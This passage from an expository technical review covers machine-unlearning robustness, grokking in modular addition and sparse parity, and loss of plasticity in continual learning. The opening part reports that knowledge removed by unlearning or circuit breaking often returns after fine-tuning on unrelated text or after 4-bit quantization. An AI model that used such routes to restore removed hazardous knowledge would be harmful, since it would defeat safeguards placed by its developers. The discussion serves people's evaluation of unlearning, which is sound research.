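The results varied more for facts that Deeb and Roger invented and added by fine-tuning. These facts paired random names with random birth years, so nothing else in the training data could help a model predict them. With two of the unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. Guessing gives at least 25%, so there was little sign of hidden knowledge. With the third method, most of the facts returned. Facts added shortly before unlearning may be easier to remove, so tests that use them may make unlearning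 look more effective than it is. A model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, which confirms that learning one group of facts barely helps with the other.

Circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on unrelated Wikipedia articles, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change.

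Rounding a model's weights can restore removed knowledge without any training. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied unlearning methods that also protect a model's other abilities. On average, the unlearned models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. One model that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels went from 13% to about 89%.

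Zhang and colleagues attribute this to small weight changes. Researchers usually use a low learning rate during unlearning to protect the model's abilities, and this keeps the weights close to their original values. If the rounding grid has a step of 0.1 and unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, both values round to 0.4 and the change disappears. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that changes are likely to disappear when they are smaller than half a step.

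This may not be the whole explanation. If weights are spread evenly between grid points, rounding erases a change of 0.02 in 80% of them and turns it into a change of 0.1 in the other 20%. The average change is still 0.02, so rounding concentrates the update in fewer weights rather than canceling it. Knowledge might return partly because the noise this adds disrupts a fragile suppression. One could check by adding random errors of the same size, as Kaya did when testing whether rounding weakens refusals. Whatever the cause, rounding adds no facts, so the knowledge that returned was already in the weights.

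### Stored knowledge or nearby weights?

Fast relearning has two common explanations. The storage explanation is that the features that carried the knowledge survive, and unlearning only disconnects them from the output, as in network S. The nearness explanation is that the knowledge is gone, but the weights are still close to values that encode it, so training only has to change them slightly.

These explanations overlap more than they seem to. Deeb and Roger define removal with an example. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Unlearning has removed this fact only if the final weights would have been no different, apart from chance, had the true year been 1949. In their notation, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y must be zero:

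I(U(θ), Y) = 0

If the weights are closer to a model that answers 1948 than to one that answers 1949, they still contain the answer by this definition, so being near a particular fact counts as storing it. Nearness is a separate explanation only if it means a general readiness to learn, such as familiarity with a script or a question format, which would help the model learn a false date as quickly as the true one.

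Distance alone predicts relearning speed poorly. In the example with one hidden unit, the nearest weights that fit the missing example are about 0.8 away from network S and 1.3 away from network N, but the first step changes network S's output 100 times as much as network N's. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise argues that resistance to relearning depends on both which weights unlearning changed and how far they moved.

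Another approach is to test whether the loss stays low along the straight line between two models' weights. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) conclude from such tests that most approximate unlearning methods produce models that work differently inside from retrained ones. But a network and its permuted copy can also fail this test, even though they would relearn at exactly the same speed, so the test alone can't show whether two models would relearn at different speeds.

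*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for storage. The researchers trained transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that omitted some of the grammar's rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their output, but they could still interpret those rules in prompts for far longer. Their internal representations of omitted and retained rules with the same meaning also stayed nearly identical. Those representations eventually decayed as noise in the training updates accumulated. The decay time scaled with the inverse square of the learning rate, while the time to suppress the output scaled with its inverse.

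*Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on one language and then another, and compared them with models trained only on the second language. The models that had forgotten the first language relearned it faster than the other models learned it. The study also exchanged layers between the two kinds of model to help locate the layers responsible for this advantage.

The recovery of independent facts and the effects of unrelated text and rounding suggest that the unlearning methods tested left knowledge stored in the model, at least for facts. The Korean experiment is less decisive because the relearning text teaches Korean. The reference-start student could have learned quickly because it still held Korean vocabulary and grammar, or because its weights were better suited to learning a second language in general.

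Training it on an artificial language of equal difficulty would help separate these possibilities. If it learned Korean much faster than the artificial language, and the oracle didn't, the advantage would be specific to Korean. The oracle is necessary because a real skill can be easier to learn than an artificial one, even for a model that never had it. Marosi and Antal's chess models, which had never trained on replies to check, needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn a scrambled version of the rule as the real one, although both were equally hard for a new model.

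Experimenters also need to control the wording of the relearning text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that text with the same sentence structure as the forgotten material restored it more effectively than text on the same topic. A model may therefore seem to recover knowledge of a subject because fine-tuning has reversed its response to a familiar kind of sentence. To rule this out, an experimenter could keep the sentence structure fixed and vary only whether the facts are true.

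## How can networks with the same accuracy be at different stages of learning?

A network can keep learning long after its accuracy has stopped changing. In *grokking*, which Alethea Power and colleagues first described, a network fits its training data early, does badly on new examples for a long time, and then learns to answer them correctly. Two copies saved at different times during that long period can have the same accuracy, even though the earlier one needs far more training before it generalizes.

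### The plateau in modular addition

The standard example is addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Each training step used all the training pairs, so one step was one epoch. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

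Copies saved at epochs 2,000 and 9,000 would both get every training pair right and do badly on the test pairs. If both continued training in the same way, the later copy would generalize after about 1,000 more epochs and the earlier one after about 8,000. Networks from different runs can also be at different stages at the same epoch. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks from different random starting weights. All five had finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but they generalized at different times.

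### How the finished network adds

Nanda and colleagues took the finished network apart and found that it adds numbers by combining rotations. It turns a number a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called a frequency. It stores the cosine and sine of this angle, does the same for b, and combines them with identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

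For each possible answer c, it then produces a logit, the score that softmax later turns into a probability. The logit is approximately a weighted sum of the terms

cos(w(a + b − c))

over a few frequencies. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. One frequency isn't enough, because with k = 14 an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. With k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so the two frequencies together rule it out.

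The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five key frequencies, and the sum of cosines explained 95% of the variation in its logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

### Measuring progress during the plateau

Nanda and colleagues used these frequencies to define two measures of progress during training. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies (and a constant) remain in the logits, so it is low if the addition algorithm works by itself. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs with the key frequencies removed, so it is low if the network can answer those pairs from memory.

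A simplified example shows how both can change while accuracy doesn't. Suppose each logit is the sum of a generalizing part and a memorizing part. Both parts support the correct answer on training pairs, but the memorizing part supports a wrong answer on test pairs. The table gives the correct answer's lead over its rival in three copies of a network.

| | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|
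| Strength of the generalizing part | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Strength of the memorizing part | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Lead on a training pair | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lead on a test pair | −8 | −2 | 2 |
| Lead on a training pair, generalizing part removed | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Lead on a test pair, generalizing part only | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Copies A and B get every training pair right and every test pair wrong. From A to C, restricted loss would steadily fall and excluded loss would steadily rise, but test accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% between B and C.

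In the real network, the two measures divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation. Here the addition circuit formed well before test accuracy rose. Accuracy rose during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorized answers that had been masking the circuit's output. The sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and then dropped sharply during cleanup.

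Researchers derive these measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, a practical drawback that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as typical of such work. Each network settles on its own frequencies, so Nanda and colleagues had to finish training before they knew which ones to track. They suggest avoiding this by removing each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and taking the largest resulting loss. But they could not predict when the rise would come.

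### Progress when nothing has been learned yet

Accuracy can plateau even without memorization. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sparse parity. Each input is a string of random values, +1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of a few of them, such as 3 out of 50. The network isn't given their positions. A guess based on only two of the three correct positions is right half the time, the same as chance, so finding some of the positions seems to give no signal.

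Most of the experiments used fresh examples at every step, so there was nothing to memorize. Accuracy still stayed near 50% for a long time before rising abruptly. Training probably wasn't searching at random for the right positions, because some runs should then have succeeded almost immediately by luck, and none did in a million trials. The time to success also depended much more on the network's starting weights than on which examples it was trained on.

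Barak and colleagues proved for some networks that, at the start of training, the gradient averaged over many examples differs slightly between the relevant positions and the others. Training amplifies this difference. They tracked this process by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values, a distance that grew throughout the plateau.

An analysis of an idealized network shows why accuracy lags behind learning. The network multiplies three weighted sums, each over a different third of the input, and each third contains one relevant value. Suppose the input has 300 values and every weight starts at 1. Under gradient flow, with a loss that always rewards larger correct outputs, the irrelevant weights stay at 1 while each relevant weight w grows at a rate of w², so w = 1/(1 − t), where t is the elapsed time as a fraction of the time at which w would become infinite.

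| Time elapsed | 0% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant weights | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 50.2% | 52.8% | 66.1% | 93.7% |

Halfway through, the relevant weights have doubled, but a tester would need hundreds of thousands of random examples to notice any improvement in accuracy. This is because each sum also contains 99 irrelevant values, which together usually outweigh the relevant one until its weight reaches about 7.

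When Barak and colleagues limited the number of training examples and used weight decay, they also saw grokking, in which a network reaches perfect training accuracy long before good test accuracy.

### Why weight decay favors the general solution

Progress measures describe how a network moves from memorizing to generalizing, but not why it does so when its training accuracy is already perfect. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the full training loss:

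loss = cross-entropy + ½·α·‖θ‖²

Cross-entropy falls as the network gives more probability to the correct answers, and α sets the strength of weight decay. Once every training answer is right, larger logits still lower the cross-entropy, but they require larger weights, which raise the weight decay term. A circuit is more *efficient* if it produces the same logits with smaller weights. Shifting weight from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one therefore lowers the loss without changing any training answer.

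Memorizing requires a larger sum of squared weights as the training set grows, whereas an addition algorithm handles new pairs without any increase. Suppose that memorizing adds 0.05 to the sum for each example, while the general algorithm always requires 100. Memorizing then requires a smaller sum than the algorithm with 1,000 examples (50), but a larger one with 4,000 (200). The two are equal at 2,000 examples, which is the *critical dataset size* in this case.

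This explains why the network ends up with the general solution, but not why it does so late in training. To explain the delay, Varma and colleagues also assume that training develops the generalizing circuit more slowly than the memorizing one. In a simulation where both circuits developed equally fast, test loss fell along with training loss and there was no grokking.

In networks trained on random labels, which a network can only memorize, the weight norm needed for a given logit rose with the number of examples. It did not rise in networks that relied almost entirely on the addition algorithm. The account also fits a result of Nanda and colleagues, whose networks generalized immediately when trained on at least 60% of the pairs but did not generalize within 40,000 epochs when trained on 10% or 20%.

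### Ungrokking

If efficiency determines which solution a network learns, the change from memorizing to generalizing should be reversible. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had learned to generalize would go back to memorizing if it continued training on a small enough part of the data. They called this *ungrokking*.

To test the prediction, researchers trained networks on all the pairs and then on only a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%. The transition was sharp, and its location didn't depend on the strength of weight decay. The theory predicts this too, because stronger weight decay penalizes both circuits more without changing which is more efficient. Ungrokking also occurred on other modular-arithmetic tasks and on tasks that combine permutations.

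This kind of forgetting requires no new information, since the subset contains only pairs the network has already seen. Someone who monitored accuracy only on the fine-tuning data would miss it.

According to the theory, the two circuits can coexist when the dataset is near the critical size. Varma and colleagues looked for this in 200 training runs on datasets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. In at least six runs, test accuracy rose late and only partway.

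The critical size depends on the network as well as the task. Networks that had already generalized kept about 70% test accuracy when retrained on 800 to 1,000 pairs, but a new network needed about 2,000 pairs to reach the same level. The critical size also varied with the starting weights, perhaps because some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others. Two networks with perfect accuracy could therefore respond differently to the same reduced dataset.

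### Large weights, fixed features and rounding errors

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because some networks grok without it. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that gradient descent also tends to produce efficient circuits, though less strongly than weight decay does. Others have proposed different causes of the delay.

Ziming Liu and co-workers proposed that networks generalize only when the overall size of their weights, called the weight norm, lies in a middle range. A network that starts with very large weights memorizes quickly but generalizes only after weight decay has shrunk them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers can create or remove this delay, known as grokking, by controlling the starting norm, both on arithmetic and on other tasks.

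Tanishq Kumar, Kaifeng Lyu and their co-workers instead linked grokking to a change from *lazy training* to feature learning. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the tangent kernel hardly changes. The network first fits the data with the features it started with and learns useful new ones later. In shallow networks trained with squared error, this change can happen without weight decay.

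The two-weight network f(x) = abx shows that how lazily a network trains can depend on how its weights encode a function. Starting weights (a, b) of (2, 2) and (8, 0.5) both give a slope of 4. As gradient flow raises the slope to 5, the kernel a² + b² grows from 8 to 10 in the first network but only from 64.25 to about 64.5 in the second, so the second trains more lazily.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found a third cause in the arithmetic of softmax. Doubling every logit leaves the network's answers unchanged but lowers the loss if they are correct. For example, with two possible answers, doubling the logits so that the correct one's lead grows from 2 to 4 cuts the loss from 0.127 to 0.018. After a network had fitted its training data, its gradient pointed mostly in the direction of larger logits.

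Without weight decay, this growth eventually makes learning stop. Softmax adds up the exponentials of the logits. If the correct answer's logit is 25 higher than the others, each wrong answer contributes only about 10⁻¹¹ as much to the sum as the correct one, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds that contribution away. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient for the correct answer. Prieto and colleagues call this *softmax collapse*.

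They tested the explanation in several ways, using modular addition and similar tasks:

- Computing softmax at 64-bit precision delayed the collapse and let some networks generalize further.
- Replacing the exponential with a function that grows more slowly produced grokking without weight decay, in a setting where ordinary softmax left test accuracy at chance. The weight norm rose substantially, so a falling norm isn't necessary for grokking.
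- Removing the part of the gradient that lies along the current weights made networks generalize quickly, without first overfitting.

Two networks on the same plateau may therefore differ in whether they are still learning, as well as in how soon they will generalize. One may be learning slowly while rounding errors have stopped the other from learning.

These accounts are partly compatible, since weight decay could help both by opposing the growth of the logits, as Prieto and colleagues argue, and by favoring efficient circuits, as Varma and colleagues argue. But the success of the modified softmax shows that, at least on these tasks, networks can learn the general solution without an explicit penalty on weight size.

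### Does grokking occur in larger models?

Language models see most of their training text at most a few times, so they have less opportunity to memorize first and generalize later. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on five-digit addition, and its training and test losses fell together when it got new examples at every step. When they restricted training to 700 examples, the model grokked, meaning its test loss fell long after its training loss did.

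In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar delay in language-model pretraining. They used BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other isn't. For each pair, they found the shortest phrase that captures the contrast and its relevant context. If the phrase had appeared in the pretraining text, they counted the pair as training data, and otherwise as validation data. They observed delayed generalization for five grammatical phenomena.

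This evidence is weaker than that from the arithmetic experiments. Phrases that appear in the training text are likely to be more common than those that don't, so a model might master them earlier for that reason alone. A language model also learns many skills at once. Varma and colleagues expect these skills to vary widely in efficiency and learning speed, but their explanation of a sharp rise requires two groups of circuits with nothing in between.

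*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats the effect of model size as a competition between the time needed to memorize and the time needed to generalize. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) cites several demonstrations of the effect in networks other than transformers.

### Do networks on the plateau compute the same function?

The copies saved at epochs 2,000 and 9,000 have roughly equal scores, but they can't compute exactly the same function. Restricted loss depends only on the logits and the chosen frequencies, so two networks with the same outputs on all 12,769 pairs must have the same restricted loss. Restricted loss fell during the plateau, so the outputs must have changed, and it showed progress that accuracy didn't.

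Two networks can give the correct answer on every possible input without being exactly equivalent. For example, networks that solve modular addition with different frequencies give the same answers but different logits.

The table shows which measures of progress would agree for any two exactly equivalent networks.

| Measure | What it requires | Same for exactly equivalent networks? |
|---|---|---|
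| Size of the correct answer's lead | Outputs | Yes |
| Restricted and excluded loss | Outputs and a list of frequencies | Yes, with the same list |
| Share of the logits due to the addition algorithm | Outputs on all inputs | Yes |
| Concentration of the weights in a few frequencies | Weights | No |
| Sum of squared weights | Weights | No |
| Distance moved from the starting weights | Current and starting weights | No |

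Nanda and colleagues found the key frequencies in the final network's weights, but they could have found them from the outputs alone, because the same frequencies dominate the logits. Varma and colleagues used outputs to estimate the strength of each circuit. They measured how much of the logits the addition algorithm could explain and attributed the rest to memorization, although they warn that this tends to overestimate the algorithm's share. Both methods are practical because the task has so few possible inputs that researchers can run the network on all of them, which they couldn't do with a language model.

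Barak and colleagues compute their distance measure from the weights, but the progress it shows may also be visible in the function's outputs. In their idealized network, the average over all inputs of the output times the correct answer is w³, which rises from 1 to 8 during the first half of training while accuracy hardly changes. The distance can also be misleading, because reordering the hidden units can change it without changing the function.

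Efficiency is harder to classify. Varma and colleagues measured it from the weight norm, which rescaling can change without changing the function. But if weight decay has already brought the norm close to the smallest value that can produce the function, the norm approximates the function's representation cost, which is a function-based measure. Generalizing may replace memorizing because the memorizing function requires a large weight norm, not because the network encodes that function badly.

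Grokking therefore shows that a network's accuracy is a poor predictor of how it will respond to further training. It doesn't show that two networks that compute the same function would respond differently. Changing the overall size of the starting weights doesn't show this either, because it usually changes the function too. For example, doubling every weight in a three-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies its output by eight.

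A better test would start from a single network on the plateau. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues used has ReLU units and no normalization layers, so an experimenter could copy it and rescale the copy's hidden units without changing its function. The experimenter could then reset the optimizer's running averages and train the original and the rescaled copy on the same pairs to see whether the encoding alone affects how soon a network generalizes.

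## Why do some trained networks learn new tasks poorly?

The grokking networks trained on a single task. When the task keeps changing, a network can get worse at learning, until it learns new tasks worse than a network with new random weights. Researchers call this *loss of plasticity*. It differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at its old tasks.

"Plasticity loss" has two meanings. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues use it in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) to mean that a network can't lower its training loss as effectively as a randomly initialized one. Others use it to mean that a network still fits its training data but does worse on new examples. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still separates the two, and a network can have one problem without the other.

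Experimenters usually train one network on a long sequence of tasks and measure how well it learns each one. This works only if the tasks are equally hard. Tasks with random labels meet that condition, because one set of labels is as hard to memorize as another. Another approach is to copy the network periodically and train the copy on a task reserved for testing.

### Warm starts and long sequences of tasks

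In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained image classifiers on half of a dataset and then on all of it. They compared these "warm-started" networks with networks trained on all the data from new random weights. The table gives accuracy on held-out images for networks trained with the Adam optimizer. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and logistic regression is a classifier without hidden layers.

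| Network | Start | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | New | 78.0% | 41.4% | 93.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Warm | 74.4% | 35.0% | 93.5% |
| Three-layer tanh network | New | 39.4% | 11.6% | 76.7% |
| Three-layer tanh network | Warm | 36.1% | 9.9% | 69.4% |
| Logistic regression | New | 33.8% | 10.2% | 22.4% |
| Logistic regression | Warm | 33.3% | 9.9% | 22.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the warm-started ResNet fitted its training data as well as the newly initialized one but generalized worse. A few epochs of training on the first half of the data were enough to harm generalization. Some learning rates and batch sizes closed the gap, but training then took as long as it did from a new initialization, and the final weights bore little relation to the warm-started ones. Ash and Adams used no data augmentation or learning-rate schedule, so the size of the gap may differ in modern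 training.

The best-known demonstration, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), used far more tasks. It paired ImageNet's classes to make thousands of them, such as telling cats from houses. For each pair, a convolutional network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images, then moved on to the next pair. In the preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), accuracy on new images fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network.

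In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, adding five classes at a time. The task gets harder as classes accumulate, so they compared the network with one retrained from scratch on the same classes. The continually trained network was better at first but fell behind after 40 classes and ended about 5% less accurate. They also trained a simulated ant to walk. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, even when floor friction was held constant.

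Later work narrows the conclusion that standard deep learning fails when tasks keep changing, which came from experiments where the tasks changed abruptly. When Lyle and colleagues replaced only 1% of a dataset's random labels at a time, the network kept learning almost as well as before, but larger replacements caused steeper declines. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) also found less of a problem with gradual change. Dohare and colleagues themselves avoided most of the decline in learning on the ImageNet tasks with an ordinary penalty on large weights.

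### Does it happen in language models?

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained transformers with 5 to 314 million non-embedding weights. They trained the models on 5 billion tokens in each of eight languages, then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of each model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell.

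The smallest models got worse at learning Vietnamese immediately after the first cycle. Larger ones improved for a while, because practice with other languages helped, and then began to decline. The turning point T, counted in blocks of 5 billion tokens, grew with the number of weights P:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

Doubling a model's size therefore lets it train on about 1.8 times as many tokens before the decline begins. With the unrounded exponent, the formula predicts a turning point at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. That agrees with Springer and colleagues, who found that overtraining harmed a 1-billion-weight model but not 7-billion-weight ones. However, both predictions are for models much larger than any in the experiment. The smaller models in the experiment also trained at learning rates up to three times as high,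 which could have made them decline sooner.

The effect is small. Most of the reported changes are a percent or two of the area under the loss curve. They are measured against the same model after its first cycle, so these models may still learn Vietnamese faster than a new model would. Abrupt changes of language aren't necessary for the decline, because three of the smaller models also declined when all eight languages were mixed throughout training.

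### How a network stops learning

The simplest of several proposed mechanisms is a unit that never activates. Suppose a network contains the unit 2·ReLU(x − 5), and x always lies between 0 and 1. The unit's output is always zero, so changing its outgoing weight has no effect. ReLU is flat there, so small changes to the incoming weight and bias have no effect either. The loss gradients for all three parameters are therefore zero, and gradient descent on the loss can't change the unit. Weight decay doesn't reactivate it, because shrinking the incoming weight and bias by the same factor keeps ReLU's input negative.

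Lyle and colleagues observed units dying in a small network that was memorizing random labels. Just after the labels changed, large gradients pushed the inputs of some units down across the whole dataset. The opposite shift also causes problems, because a ReLU unit whose input is always positive behaves like a linear unit. It still passes gradients, but a network with many such units can express fewer functions.

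Weight growth can also make a network learn new tasks poorly. In a network with normalization layers, larger weights lower the effective learning rate, as derived earlier. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, point out that this rate can fall almost to zero while the network still has much to learn, and they prevent this by holding the size of the weights constant. Adam has a similar problem even without normalization, because it limits how far a weight can move per step. A step of 0.001 changes a weight of 0.1 by 1%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.01%.

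The third and fourth mechanisms, loss of rank and poor conditioning, are easiest to explain together. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units, whose activities are (1, 1) on one input and (1, −1) on another. If we train only the output weights, the tangent kernel for the two inputs is

K = [2, 0; 0, 2]

The network can correct any pair of errors equally fast. Now suppose the first activity grows to 10 on both inputs. The kernel becomes

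K = [101, 99; 99, 101]

An error that the two inputs share now shrinks at a rate proportional to 200, while a difference between their errors shrinks at a rate proportional to 2. A step size of 0.005 removes the shared error at once but reduces the difference by only 1% per step, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 230 steps. A step size above 0.01 makes training diverge. For squared error, these two rates are also the curvatures of the loss, which curves sharply in one direction and is nearly flat in the other.

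If the first activity grew to 1,000, the layer would hardly distinguish the two inputs. Dohare and colleagues measured rank by counting how many singular values make up 99% of the total, which would give this layer a rank of one. Rank also falls when units become copies of one another.

Lyle and colleagues trained networks to output random numbers plus a large constant. The networks encoded the constant in one direction of the hidden layer, where it was much larger than everything else the layer encoded. The larger the constant, the worse the networks later learned new targets, even though the first task had not changed during training.

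None of these mechanisms explains every case. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) examined feature rank, the number of saturated units, and the norm and rank of the weights. Each was positively correlated with plasticity on some problems and negatively correlated on others. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) found that inactive units, low rank and shrinking updates were not enough to explain the loss across its experiments, and proposed curvature instead. In the 53-million-weight language model of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, over 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive, but their 12-million-weight model kept getting worse at Vietnamese without any such increase in inactive units. The average size of the weights didn't track the decline consistently either.

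Lyle and colleagues explain these failures by arguing that there are several independent causes, so blocking one leaves the others in place. They found that the causes tend to produce a similar result, a badly conditioned tangent kernel. Combining layer normalization with weight decay almost eliminated loss of plasticity in their artificial tasks. Dohare and colleagues had found that a different method, batch normalization, made the loss worse. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) reports that deep linear networks don't lose plasticity, which suggests that the nonlinear activations matter. *AltNet* (December 2025) still described the precise cause as unknown.

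### Adding parts that cancel

A trained network and a newly initialized one compute different functions, so the trained one may learn a new task slowly because it has to correct confident answers from its earlier training. A stricter test is to change a trained network's weights without changing its outputs, and then continue training.

Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, did this with programs that learn to play video games from the score. The game-playing program, or agent, has a network that estimates the future reward of each possible action. They split the network into an encoder φ (the early layers) and a head h (the last two). At a chosen moment, they froze the head's weights θ and added two more heads with identical random weights, θ₁ = θ₂. With z = φ(x), the output became

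h(z; θ) + h(z; θ₁) − h(z; θ₂)

Only θ₁ and the encoder continue to train. At first the last two terms cancel, so the new network computes exactly the same function as the old one. As θ₁ moves away from θ₂, the difference between the two terms corrects the old head's output.

In the tangent kernel, the head's contribution now comes from the random weights θ₁ instead of the old weights θ. The encoder's contribution is unchanged because the gradients that reach it through the two new heads also cancel. The first gradient step therefore differs only in the head.

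For example, suppose the whole head is the inactive unit 2·ReLU(x − 5), and the target output at x = 1 is 1. The loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.1. In the second row, we add ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) and train the first of these two units. In the third row, we replace the old unit with 0·ReLU(x).

| | Output at x = 6, before training | Output at x = 1, before training | After one step | After two steps |
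|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged unit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With two canceling units | 2 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| With the unit reset | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

All three networks give the same outputs on inputs between 0 and 1, but only the two modified ones can learn. Injection also preserves the output at x = 6, but the reset changes it, so the reset network matches the original only on the tested inputs.

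Nikishin and colleagues tested injection on 57 Atari games, usually applying it 50 million frames into a 200-million-frame run. Judging the learning curves by eye, they found consistent improvement in 12 games, minor improvement in 18, a negligible effect in 24 and harm in 3. In Phoenix, where the score had stopped rising, injection doubled the final score. It made no difference in Assault, where the agent had reached a stage that required it to shoot sideways. Shooting sideways had been useless until then, so the agent lacked the right experience rather than plasticity.

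Keeping the outputs the same is especially useful because an agent's choices determine its training data. Resetting part of the network immediately changes how the agent plays, and it may improve because it stumbles on something new. After an injection, the agent starts out making the same choices as before. Nikishin and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came from clearing the optimizer's running averages, and found that most of it came from the new weights. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used injection to locate the problem. In two simulated movement tasks, it compared injecting the network that chooses actions with injecting the one that estimates their value, and the results pointed to the value network as the source.

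### Restored plasticity or added capacity?

Injection keeps the number of trainable weights the same, but it triples the number of heads. The final network adds a new head's output to the old head's output, and a single head of the original size might not be able to express that sum. The agent may therefore have improved because its network became larger.

The experiments don't show whether injection helps by restoring plasticity or by adding capacity. Injection helped less in larger networks, which fits either explanation, since larger networks may both keep their plasticity longer and need less extra capacity. Doubling the width of the last two layers during training gave no significant improvement, but it also disturbed the outputs, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of added capacity. A network that was larger from the beginning scored about as well as one that received an injection,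 as one would expect if capacity were the main cause.

A better control would insert two copies of a head that had already trained for a long time on the same encoder's features, arranged so that they cancel each other out. The network would be just as large and its outputs would again be unchanged, but the trainable copy wouldn't start from random weights. If random heads still worked better, size couldn't be the reason.

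### Resetting units in place

Resetting units avoids the problem of added size. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that a growing number of units became silent as game-playing agents trained. Changing targets seem to be the main reason. On CIFAR-10, the number of silent units fell during training with fixed labels but rose sharply each time the researchers shuffled the labels. Removing the silent units didn't affect the agents' performance, so these units hadn't contributed to later learning either.

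Their method, ReDo, periodically looks for such units, gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. If a unit's contribution is c·ReLU(wx + b), the reset replaces one zero with another:

c·0 = 0·ReLU(w′x + b′)

On the left, the unit's activity is zero, so none of its weights can change. On the right, only the outgoing weight is zero, so the unit can start to learn whenever it is active, as a LoRA adapter does from its usual initialization. If both the incoming and outgoing weights were zero, the unit could not learn either. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) describes an earlier proposal that units can become "mutually frozen" even when both sets of weights are only close to zero.

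On 17 Atari games, ReDo prevented the performance collapse that otherwise occurred when agents made more gradient updates per move. It worked better than weight decay or periodically resetting a whole layer. Doubling or quadrupling the network's width helped only slightly and never matched ReDo at the original width, so a shortage of weights doesn't explain the result. Resetting random units, or the most active ones, made performance collapse.

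The best-performing version of ReDo doesn't preserve the outputs exactly. Sokar and colleagues usually reset every unit whose activity was at most 10% of its layer's average, because this worked better than resetting only completely inactive units. ReDo still improved performance at a threshold of 2.5%, which changes the outputs less. Giving the reset units random outgoing weights, which changes the outputs more, worked equally well or worse. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on changing the function, though a direct comparison at a threshold of zero would be stronger evidence.

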